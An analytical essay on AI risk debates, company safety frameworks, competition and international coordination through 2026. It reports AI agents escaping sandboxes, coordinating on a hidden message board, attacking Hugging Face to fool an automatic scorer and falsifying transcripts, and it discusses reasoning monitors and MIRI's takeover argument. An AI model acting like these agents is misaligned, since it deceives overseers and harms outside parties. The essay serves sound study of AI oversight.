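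## The case that these are not the main danger

Duvenaud granted that aligned AI might be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment. If so, the alignment problem could matter more than any of the dangers described so far. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) is the fullest statement of that view. MIRI expects superintelligence to kill everyone no matter who builds it, so races and weak institutions matter mainly because they bring it closer. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, also play down these dangers, but because they expect AI to change society slowly enough for people to notice and correct their mistakes.

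### If alignment decides everything

MIRI first argues that AI will surpass the abilities of the best people. The Go program AlphaGo Zero started from scratch and was better than any human player three days later. A system with general abilities might also improve very fast, partly because it could work on its own design.

Such a system would also pursue goals persistently, because finishing a long and difficult project requires working around obstacles. MIRI gives the example of the chess program Stockfish, which, without any hostility toward its opponent, changes its plans whenever the opponent gets in the way and keeps playing to win. People who tried to switch off a superintelligence or change its goal would be obstacles to almost any goal it had.

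MIRI doubts that developers can choose a system's goal. Outer alignment means picking a goal that would be safe for a very capable system to pursue, but MIRI thinks the more basic difficulty is inner alignment, which means getting a particular goal into the system at all. Training rewards behaviour, and a model can behave well without having the goal its developers wanted. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but they ended up wanting things like sweet and fatty food. Those cravings were a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food.

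A superintelligence with the wrong goal would have reasons to get rid of people, who consume resources it could use and might build a rival. It would probably succeed. A mind working 10,000 times as fast as a human would do nearly 200 years of thinking in a week, although MIRI accepts that physical experiments wouldn't speed up as much.

MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively soon. Their argument has four main steps, so a total of 90% requires about 97% confidence in each, given the ones before it. At 80% each, the total would be 41%, which is still high enough to justify most of what MIRI recommends.

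### How it changes the priorities

If MIRI is right, nobody wins the race, and a democracy that builds superintelligence gets the same result as a dictatorship. People who used it to seize power would soon lose that power to the AI. Gradual disempowerment might not have time to happen.

Suppose superintelligence has a 90% chance of killing everyone, and if it doesn't, there is a 50% chance that whoever controls it will abuse it. The chance of a good outcome is then 5%. Ensuring that a trustworthy group builds it would raise that only to 10%, while a delay that cut the risk of extinction to 50% would raise it to 25%. But if the risk of extinction starts at 10%, the chance of a good outcome is 45%. A trustworthy builder would raise it to 90%, and a perfect solution to the alignment problem only to 50%. Much of the disagreement about priorities is therefore about how hard alignment is.

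MIRI puts gaining time ahead of alignment research. It wants to build an off switch and then halt progress toward superintelligence. It thinks alignment could easily take several generations of researchers, and it expects even a well-funded crash programme to fail because too few people can tell a good proposal from a fatal one. MIRI hopes that people who don't expect extinction will also support the off switch, since it would help with smaller accidents, such as AI agents that get stuck in a loop and slow down the internet.

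In practice, this puts MIRI close to people who mainly fear the race, but MIRI would be harder to satisfy. An agreement that let every developer continue at a careful pace might remove most of the danger from racing, but MIRI would still expect their AI to kill everyone a few years later.

The argument is weakest on speed. MIRI claims in its essay that once AI can do something at all, it very soon "vastly outstrips any human's ability" to do it. One critic replied that this wasn't true of chess, programming or essay writing, and a defender of the essay agreed that the wording was exaggerated. If AI about as good as human experts exists for several years before anything far better, developers can use it for safety research and governments can see what is coming. Another critic thought three such years would make an AI takeover about a third as likely. MIRI's defenders doubt that anyone can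 predict those years well enough to rely on them.

### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argues that AI will change society as other powerful technologies have, through many separate decisions by people and organisations. The paper compares AI to electricity, so "normal" does not mean minor.

They distinguish four stages. Invention produces better methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. In adoption, people decide to use the products. Diffusion takes longest, because organisations and sometimes laws have to change. Different things limit the speed of each stage, and a better model removes only some of these limits. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious.

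People also don't always use a technology they have access to. Narayanan and Kapoor report in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day.

Suppose a new drug takes two years to discover and ten years to test and approve. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, the whole process still takes 10.2 years, only 15% less than before. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also use drug testing as an example in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, but they want people to go on to ask how to make the testing faster.

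On safety, Narayanan and Kapoor separately argue that people cause harm with AI when they deploy it, so many of the best limits can be outside the model. For example, a bank can limit the damage from an AI system, aligned or not, by requiring approval before it moves more than $1,000. In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

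### Resilience or restriction

Slow adoption does not protect against criminals, who can use a model without first reorganising a company. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They propose resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

They prefer it to restricting who can have powerful models, because restriction depends on a single barrier. The main techniques for building AI are widely known, whereas nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They think open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restriction gains a few months at most unless governments keep extending it to more models and more research. If one breakthrough makes training much cheaper, the barrier fails all at once, and a country that relied on it will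 have few other defences.

Computer security is their best example. For years, programs that automatically search software for faults have been far better at finding them than unaided people, and anyone can download these programs. Defenders used them too, and software became safer. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the early years were rough, and that 15-year-olds were able to bring down major websites. They want governments to pay for similar testing at schools, hospitals and power grids. They would also screen DNA orders, as Barak would, and track dangerous materials to guard against biological weapons.

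Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, which they admit is a weakness, and the US government has provided little of these so far. If a government is too disorganised to restrict AI, it may also be too disorganised to prepare for it. Resilience also works best against attacks that leave most of society intact, so it doesn't address MIRI's worry that an AI would wait to attack until nobody could recover. But better hospital security is useful whoever is right about superintelligence, and governments could build an off switch as well.

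### Which claims held up in 2026

The economic claims have held up best. In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor could point to average economic growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), a talk published in November on the blog How to Think About Technology, describes generative AI adoption as so normal that it is boring.

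But AI companies themselves have adopted AI quickly. Narayanan told machine-learning researchers in his 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, that the question of how to adapt was reaching their field first. A developer can use its new model internally on the day it is ready, without waiting for customers or regulators. The slow stages in the theory may do little to slow recursive self-improvement, even if they slow everything else. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress has strict speed limits.

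In a September 2026 post, Narayanan argued that handing tasks to AI is still several steps away from an intelligence explosion, because people still do the hard-to-specify work between tasks and remain a bottleneck. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers clearly rejected papers that leading AI agents had produced in a test of open-ended research. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), Lambert thinks that self-improvement is real but won't lead to a sudden takeoff. However, Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of help from AI.

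Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their position somewhat. In 2025 they thought researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, though they acknowledged in a footnote that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if somebody achieved it. By September 2026, Narayanan was describing fully automated AI research as the point where human control could break down, and he said regulating it would be better than limiting compute. He still doesn't expect it to produce superintelligence, but people who do could also support regulating it.

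The year's events fit less well with their claim that AI would greatly surpass people at "relatively few real-world cognitive tasks". On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof has 17 million lines of computer-checkable code and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day. Yudkowsky, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), said that only a week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof around 2035. Yudkowsky fears that the same methods will work on anything people can test, including AI research.

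Narayanan and Kapoor have a partial reply. A computer can check a proof, and they expect AI to do much worse when answers are hard to check. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) also points out that people still choose the problems and suggest the first strategies. But many valuable tasks are easy to check, so AI could still surpass people at many of them.

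They also predicted that AI wouldn't outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In the experiment with Save the Children, AI increased donations by three times as much as professional fundraisers did. That counts against the prediction, although giving a few pence to charity is only very mildly against one's interests.

Events have most weakened the claim that control is fairly easy. By September 2026 there had been three major incidents in which AI agents got out of their test environments and took unauthorised actions, according to Moody's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026). People recovered from all three, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but developers who had strong reasons to contain their agents had failed to contain them. In November, Kapoor and colleagues called alignment one part of a broad set of defences, which sounds less confident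 than the 2025 guide.

### More than one attempt

A related argument for optimism is that developers will have many attempts at alignment. Today's systems are already fairly general, yet far too weak to overpower humanity. If abilities keep growing in small steps, developers will align dozens of systems before any of them could take over, and learn something from each. The first system that could take over would then come late in a long series of attempts, and earlier AI would have helped to build it. The difficulty of removing AI from the economy once it had spread would not by itself make it dangerous, since electricity is also hard to remove.

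Defenders of MIRI's view reply that even with slow growth, there is still a final step from AI that can't take over to AI that can. Someone who raises a dragon in a city may have ten years of experience with it while it is small, but still has to guess how it will behave once it can defeat the army. Suppose 24 things change at that final step. If developers see early signs of half of them and foresee half of the rest, six will still surprise them. If each surprise has a 10% chance of being fatal, the chance that at least one is fatal is 47%.

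The optimists say that MIRI has to show why lessons from weaker systems would fail to carry over to stronger ones, because lessons often do carry over. A machine built in America, for example, usually works in Australia. They don't claim that the step is free of risk. The comparison is reassuring about ordinary faults, which can show up before a machine is shipped, but much less reassuring about an AI system that hides its goals until it is strong enough to act on them. Having many attempts therefore helps a great deal if AI systems fail openly, but might help very little if they deceive their developers.

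### If alignment were easy, or solved

A chart by the researcher Chris Olah shows a range of views on how hard alignment might be, with the difficulty of building the steam engine near the easy end. Developers could still fail at a problem that easy, but Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, doesn't expect them to.

The history of the steam engine is less comforting than it sounds, because an easy fix can still come too late. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769. Cugnot's vehicle had no brakes, because a pump had never needed them, and he is said to have driven it into a wall. Brakes are easy to add after a crash, but only if the people who would add them survive. AI developers might likewise have a method that works on one model and needs only a small change for the next, but lose control before they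 can make the change. They might also know exactly what to do but skip it because a rival is close behind, and everyone could die because of the race even though the problem was easy to solve.

A different reply to MIRI is that even a complete solution to alignment would leave other problems unsolved. Developers might still rush, the first to succeed might dominate everyone else, and people whose work had no value might have no way to protect themselves. Leaving these problems to AI is risky, since AI may already be causing them by the time it can solve them.

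One objection is that any developer with a working solution to the alignment problem would use it, because the alternative is death. Another is that properly aligned AI would share its benefits with everyone. These objections can't both rely on the same meaning of "aligned". An AI that does what its developer intends would protect the developer, but it may be very bad for everyone else. An AI that serves all of humanity would prevent much of that harm, but a developer who wants power has no reason to build it.

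Each view identifies a different first failure, and so suggests a different remedy:

| View | What fails first | What to do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | Developers run out of time to be careful | Slow down together |
| Falling behind | A careless or authoritarian rival gains a decisive advantage | Build a lead and spend part of it on safety |
| Irreversible steps | People make a permanent choice before they know enough | Delay such choices or give them an expiry date |
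| Losing the off switch | Governments can no longer halt AI | Find the chips and prepare inspections now |
| Seizure of power | A few people gain control of obedient AI | Check models for hidden loyalties and share access |
| Gradual disempowerment | Companies and states stop needing people | Tax AI and keep people in charge of important decisions |
| Alignment first | Nobody can give a superintelligence the goals they intend | Halt development until somebody can |
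| AI as normal technology | Institutions don't adapt well enough | Reform them and invest in resilience |

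## Does competition make developers less careful?

If the racing view is right, developers should drop their most time-consuming precautions as rivals catch up. People who regard AI as a normal technology expect customers, courts and concern for reputation to discourage this. The years 2025 and 2026 are a good test because the leading developers were closely matched. In 2024 many people doubted that Anthropic could keep up with OpenAI, but by April 2026 its best models were about as good.

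### What the companies promised

Most leading developers publish a safety framework, which describes the abilities that would make a model dangerous and what the company would do about them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023 and has kept a public record of every change since, so its promises are the easiest to track.

The 2023 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work falls behind. In May 2025, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that language in February 2026. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry-wide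 recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The old promise was never quite as firm as it sounded. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace an escape clause through the earlier versions:

| Version | Promise about pausing | What a careless rival changes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Pause if safeguards fall behind | Anthropic might loosen its limits in an "extreme emergency" |
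| October 2024 | Don't train or deploy without adequate safeguards | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival is about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| February 2026 | Delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all its close rivals have strong safeguards | The promise to delay doesn't apply |

The last row closely matches the race models, in which the danger is greatest when hostile rivals are nearly level. Anthropic no longer promises to wait in that situation. In an April revision it added that it might pause in other circumstances too, and it now says it "would strongly consider" doing so, but its executives would make that decision at the time.

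Anthropic weakened other promises as well. It had planned to protect its most capable models to level four on the five-level security scale, a level meant to stop most theft by states, but that is now a recommendation for the industry. It had also promised that once a model could do all the work of a junior researcher, it would make a written case that it had dealt with the risks. The written case is now only a recommendation, and it applies at a much higher threshold, when a model can replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost or AI is roughly doubling the pace of progress.

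Some of the changes make the policy stricter. Anthropic now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, which can cover models that only its own staff use. A trust that helps oversee the company can demand an outside review of these reports. Anthropic also promises a serious effort to match any rival's better safeguard that it could adopt at a similar cost. Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first, then warmed to it. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company would break. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the reports.

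OpenAI's original framework, from December 2023, barred further development of any model whose risk stayed at the top level after safeguards. When OpenAI rewrote it in April 2025, it added that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that this didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions offer some protection, but they allow a careless competitor to set the minimum, so a company can become much less safe than it is today while staying slightly safer than the worst developer.

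The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new text a weak commitment, partly because OpenAI hadn't decided how to respond to the most dangerous abilities. According to Fortune (2025), critics also objected that OpenAI no longer had to test whether its models could spread disinformation. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework also has an escape clause, under which the company's adoption of the measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

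### What Anthropic gave as its reasons

In a statement that Firstpost reported, Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, but the company's longer explanation is more complicated.

In a post announcing the new policy, Anthropic (2026) listed three problems with the old one. First, the danger thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. For example, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial might have helped, but more powerful models were available before it finished. Second, American politics had turned against regulation. Third, some of the safeguards seemed impossible for one company to build. The research organisation RAND had described level-five security as "currently not possible".

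Another reason, Williams and Freund report, is that the old rules gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could force the company to stop. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thought that blaming competitive pressure oversimplified the story but wasn't wrong.

Most of these problems would exist even without competition. The biology tests would be just as ambiguous if Anthropic were the only AI company. But a company without rivals could wait for better tests and better security. It would lose revenue and annoy its investors, but nobody would overtake it. So competition probably does more to explain why Anthropic changed its old promise instead of slowing down than why the promise was hard to keep.

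The political climate is also partly tied to competition. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying in September 2026, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". If the government declines to regulate AI because it fears China, the lack of regulation is partly a result of competition.

Anthropic gave up the promise before anything had forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind. It wrote that the situation it feared, in which it would stop while less careful developers carried on, "has not yet arisen". This counts against the simple explanation that companies give way under pressure.

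### Testing time and missing reports

Changes in what companies do matter more than changes in what they promise. In April 2025, The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI was automating more of its tests at the time, so the shorter reviews may not have been worse. But some dangers take people weeks to discover, however fast the automated tests run.

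The same spring, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available several weeks before it published the model's safety documentation. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without the usual safety report, explaining that the model wasn't at the frontier. That July, xAI released Grok 4 without a report and published one the following month. The companies seem to have been in a hurry, but they may also have disagreed about which releases need a report, since Google called its first release experimental and GPT-4.1 was not OpenAI's most capable model.

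Less frequent testing can be a sign of care. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the maximum interval between its full evaluations from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led its teams to favor frequent tests over thorough ones. An outsider who only counted tests would have recorded this as a decline in care.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious incident of 2026 happened inside OpenAI, before the public could use the model responsible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) begins its account in May, when the company was training new research models. Many of the AI agents in this training were supposed to work alone and offline, but some found ways to leave messages for one another and reach the internet.

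An OpenAI team noticed part of this in late May. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, but the leaders who dealt with it didn't know about the message board or understand its importance. Their repairs happened to erase the board, and they restarted the company's tests of how well its models could break into software.

On 198 of the 898 tasks in one of these tests, no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, set up a new message board and began to cooperate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Agents recognised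 that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and most joined anyway, although some refused. The effort gained them nothing because OpenAI's scorer didn't make the check they were trying to get around.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, and its staff connected the alarm to the break-in the next day.

OpenAI had run the tests with fewer safeguards than it puts on its public products. This was reasonable because testers learn little about how well a model can attack if it refuses to try. When OpenAI later ran the same kind of test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls, its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise the surrounding systems.

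That reason doesn't explain why monitoring was missing too. OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags signs of trouble, and using it would not have stopped the agents from showing what they could do. OpenAI ran the software on much of its other work but not on these tests. It estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

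OpenAI may have left the tests unmonitored because it was in a hurry, because monitoring uses expensive compute, or because nobody thought of it. The outside investigators could explain much about why the agents acted as they did, but almost nothing about OpenAI's reasons. They studied the agents' behaviour and motives, and their scope excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own investigation. The investigators were Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They took no payment and saw more than a thousand transcripts, but they had only six days at OpenAI, which could also remove non-public information from their report.

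### The pause that followed

On August 18 OpenAI announced that it was slowing its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). It paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, on its latest models meant for release. It also moved staff to safety and security work. On August 26 its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

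OpenAI stopped some of its most valuable work, at what it called significant cost, while its rivals were free to continue. This is some evidence against the simplest version of the view that racing makes developers less careful.

But the pause was narrow. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, just over two weeks after announcing the pause. According to Fortune (2026), the number of experiments per OpenAI researcher reached its highest recorded level in mid-August. The new precautions also didn't prevent another failure. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a research model escaped from a restricted training environment on September 20, and that OpenAI paused training again. Because both pauses came after an accident, they show that a competitive company will stop when something has visibly gone wrong, which is easier than stopping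 when a failure is only possible.

### What people inside the companies said

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (September 6, 2026) that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He added that OpenAI was becoming less able to rely on reading its models' reasoning, because the models were getting better at manipulating that reasoning and at working without it. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had shared safety standards, and he wanted those standards to be mandatory.

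Pachocki's essay also contains unusually direct evidence of competitive pressure. He says OpenAI directs its research toward recursive self-improvement because it believes this is "the only way to remain at the frontier", but adds that he doesn't mean greatly accelerating such research is the right thing for researchers to do collectively. A participant in a race model would reason in much the same way. However, he also gives a reason for speed that has less to do with commercial rivalry, arguing that the world will need strong, aligned AI to defend itself against dangerous AI.

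Two days after the essay appeared, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, said he was leaving. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing toward self-improving superintelligence and wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly". Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied publicly in a personal capacity. He agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to have one.

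David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October, calling the company's culture "broken" (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. By then it could cite its pauses in support, although they were responses to incidents that critics could cite against it.

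Coxon and Robinson knew far more about their employers than outsiders do. But people who think a company is careful have no reason to resign in public, so public resignations are a biased sample of staff opinion. Coxon's complaint is about racing, but a broken culture could have many causes besides competition.

### A plan from 2024, checked in 2026

*Have we already lost?*, an essay written in April 2026, compares events with the plan that many people in AI safety had followed two years earlier. Developers would first buy time with conditional promises, such as to pause if a model proved dangerous. They would then get useful research out of AI that was capable but not yet too dangerous. Finally, people would turn that research into technical and political solutions. The writer, who had helped to propose the conditional promises, thinks the last stage got the least attention and that many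 people simply hoped to "wing it".

The second part of *Have we already lost?* concludes that promises by individual companies are unlikely to hold. Other developers' frameworks were mostly looser than Anthropic's from the start, many never mention withdrawing a model, and xAI may already have broken its own. The writer is also discouraged by faster progress, disappointing results from the most ambitious alignment research, and an American government that openly opposes "AI safety". Most of the field's talent now works at Anthropic, so there are fewer people elsewhere to correct the company if it is wrong about something important or if profit distorts its judgement. Several readers disputed this, particularly for policy work, where they saw plenty of independent organisations.

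*Have we already lost?* still answers no. The third part points out that the American public distrusts AI and that most government and company safety teams have survived. Almost nobody in the industry wants to release an AI system that would kill them. Anthropic's success also makes it more plausible that a careful developer could gain a lead and use it to work on safety. A clear lead is also one of the few conditions under which Anthropic's current policy commits it to delay.

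The last reason for hope was that simple, practical alignment methods had worked better than some people expected. Models were bad at acting covertly, and nobody had seen them deliberately sabotage a developer's work. The Hugging Face attack came three months later. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts the team examined, though only on a small scale and apparently to deceive the automatic scorer, not people. But investigators could reconstruct the agents' motives because the agents had written them down. The writer was therefore right that their reasoning was still useful for monitoring, though Pachocki's warning suggests this may not last.

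### Competing to be safer

Anthropic's founders have long argued that competition can improve safety through what Amodei calls a "race to the top". Decent evidence supports this. Eleven other companies have adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's, and some have copied its filters against questions about biological weapons. These frameworks also helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. After the Hugging Face attack, Amodei wrote that every leading developer should act as if it had happened to them. He also committed Anthropic to his proposal for outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals to do the same.

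Companies sometimes do more than they promised. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company gave itself until January 2027 to build an automated system that finds ways around the company's biological safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to do so. It finished in October 2026. Investors don't always punish caution either. Anthropic's shares rose when it delayed a model in November, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

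Most of this competition is over things that customers, investors or governments can see. A filter in a public product prevents embarrassing headlines, and a good risk report reassures a regulator. But until July 2026, hardly anyone outside OpenAI could have known whether it was monitoring one of its internal tests. Companies might well compete to make their public products safer and still neglect safety inside the company, where the most capable models appear first. The gap between OpenAI's protections for ChatGPT and those for its own tests fits this pattern, although, as OpenAI says, it had other reasons for some of the difference.

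In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate framework explaining how it meets new rules in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). Once a law requires such a document, publishing one no longer shows that companies are competing to be careful.

### What would settle the question

Between 2023 and 2026, models became far more capable, the companies grew and the gap between them narrowed, and American politics turned against regulation. Any of these changes could have led companies to weaken their promises, and there are too few leading developers to provide a comparison group that faced one change without the others.

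A rough calculation shows how strongly the existing evidence suggests that competition is the main cause of weaker safety promises. Suppose someone starts out 50% confident that it is. Companies would probably have weakened some promises either way, say with a 90% chance if competition is the main cause and 60% if it isn't, so seeing the weaker promises should raise this person's confidence only to 60%. The clauses about rivals are stronger evidence. If companies would write them 80% of the time when competition is the main cause but only 20% of the time otherwise, confidence rises further, to about 86%. But companies with other motives could also use rivals as an excuse. If they would do so half the time instead of 20%, confidence rises only to about 71%.

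Better evidence would have to come from inside the companies. The most useful record might be each company's planned testing time for a model, written down in advance, alongside the time it actually spent. Suppose a company plans 30 days of testing for each of ten models, and a competitor unexpectedly launches something during four of the tests. If those four tests last 18 days on average and the other six last 29, the launches are the most likely explanation, because they couldn't have made the models easier to test. Meeting minutes would also help if they recorded who asked for a delay, what answer they got and whether anyone mentioned a competitor.

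The Decoder reports that after the Hugging Face attack, METR called on companies to log every incident in which AI agents clearly violate their developers' intentions, and to investigate the root causes of the worst ones. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major developers. That makes it less likely that OpenAI was uniquely careless, but it doesn't show that competition was to blame, since every company might have the same trouble controlling a new technology. METR's central question is what motives led the agents to misbehave. To find out whether racing makes developers less careful, an investigator would also have to ask why the people in charge left a test unmonitored, and would need their schedules and messages as well as the agents' transcripts.

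## Can rivals agree to slow down?

A company that slows down alone may lose to one that doesn't, which is partly why Anthropic and OpenAI gave themselves ways out of their safety promises. If every serious competitor slowed down together, they would have less need for these. Rivals have tried to slow down together on other dangerous technologies since 1945, and the results have varied widely.

### Four earlier attempts

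In June 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, its delegate to a new United Nations commission on atomic energy, proposed that an international authority control every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mines. Under his plan, no country could veto punishment for violations, and the United States would give up its bombs last, once the system worked. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first. Either order would have left one side vulnerable. The plan had effectively failed by the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

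The United States and the Soviet Union did better once both had large arsenals and ways to watch each other. Their 1963 test ban covered explosions in the air, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. It left out underground tests because the two sides couldn't agree on inspections. In 1972 they froze the number of missile launchers, which satellites can count. But the 1972 agreement didn't limit warheads, so both countries put several on each missile and their arsenals kept growing for years. The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000.

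The Biological Weapons Convention, also from 1972, bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then built a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at what looked like civilian laboratories and drug factories. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed bad meat. Western governments understood the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

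Biologists once paused risky experiments without a treaty. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to stop certain gene-splicing experiments until they understood the risks, and as far as anyone knows, they all did. The pause lasted only about seven months, until about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced it with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. There was hardly any money in gene splicing yet, and a biologist who cheated would have had to publish the experiment to get credit.

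| | Who had to agree | How visible cheating was | What a cheat could gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Two hostile powers, above all | Hard to see without inspectors | A nuclear monopoly | No agreement |
| Missile limits | Two hostile powers | Satellites could count launchers | Little, since both had over 1,000 missiles | Mostly kept |
| Biological weapons ban | Many states | It looked like ordinary biology | A weapon its rivals had given up | Huge Soviet violation |
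| Gene-splicing pause | A small research community | Fairly visible, through publication | A few months' lead | Kept |

Among these cases, restraint lasted where few parties had to agree, others could see violations, and cheaters gained little. But four cases can't establish a rule, and each has other explanations, such as Stalin's distrust of everyone.

### How AI compares

An agreement on AI would need fairly few parties, because a small group of companies in America and China builds the leading models, though that could change as training gets cheaper. Compliance would be harder to check than it is for missiles but easier than for biological weapons. A large data centre is hard to hide, but outsiders can't tell whether its chips are serving customers or training a forbidden model, at least until the verification methods now in development work against a state determined to evade them.

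The biggest problem is how much a side could gain by cheating, which depends on what the agreement forbids. Hiding fifty missiles made little difference when each side had over a thousand, but hiding fifty bombs in a world without nuclear weapons would have made their owner the only nuclear power. A limit is therefore usually easier to keep than a ban, which is a reason to prefer slowing AI development to halting it completely.

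If two countries agree on a pace and one secretly goes twice as fast, it gains an extra month of progress for every month it goes undetected. Inspectors who catch it within three months limit the gain to three months. But if recursive self-improvement lets it go ten times as fast, it gains 27 months in the same time, and Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one to three years could be decisive. An agreement would therefore be much easier to enforce before AI does most of the research.

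The table doesn't show how evenly matched the parties were. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected a deal that would have stopped its bomb program when the United States already knew how to make a bomb. By 1972 the two arsenals were roughly comparable, so a freeze didn't leave either side permanently behind. The United States leads in AI and intends to stay ahead, so China has some of the same reasons to refuse a slowdown that the Soviet Union had in 1946.

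### The companies' proposals

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately ..." automated AI development. Their short statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, had 1,386 signatures by September 19, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, also signed, but warned that a pacing effort would work only if it was international and that a bad version could make things worse.

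The signers asked for the means to slow down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The modesty of this request helps explain why employees of competing companies could sign the same text, but it also means that signing required nothing of their employers. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes a reader who compared a pause to braking a car, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that nobody can turn off. Another reader had no idea how anyone would measure the speed limit.

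Amodei went further in September. Two things had persuaded him that developers must slow down. AI had been speeding up AI research since about the summer, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents, if it were more capable, could take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers. The plan that Karpf criticised has three steps:

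1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, so that they can check its promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
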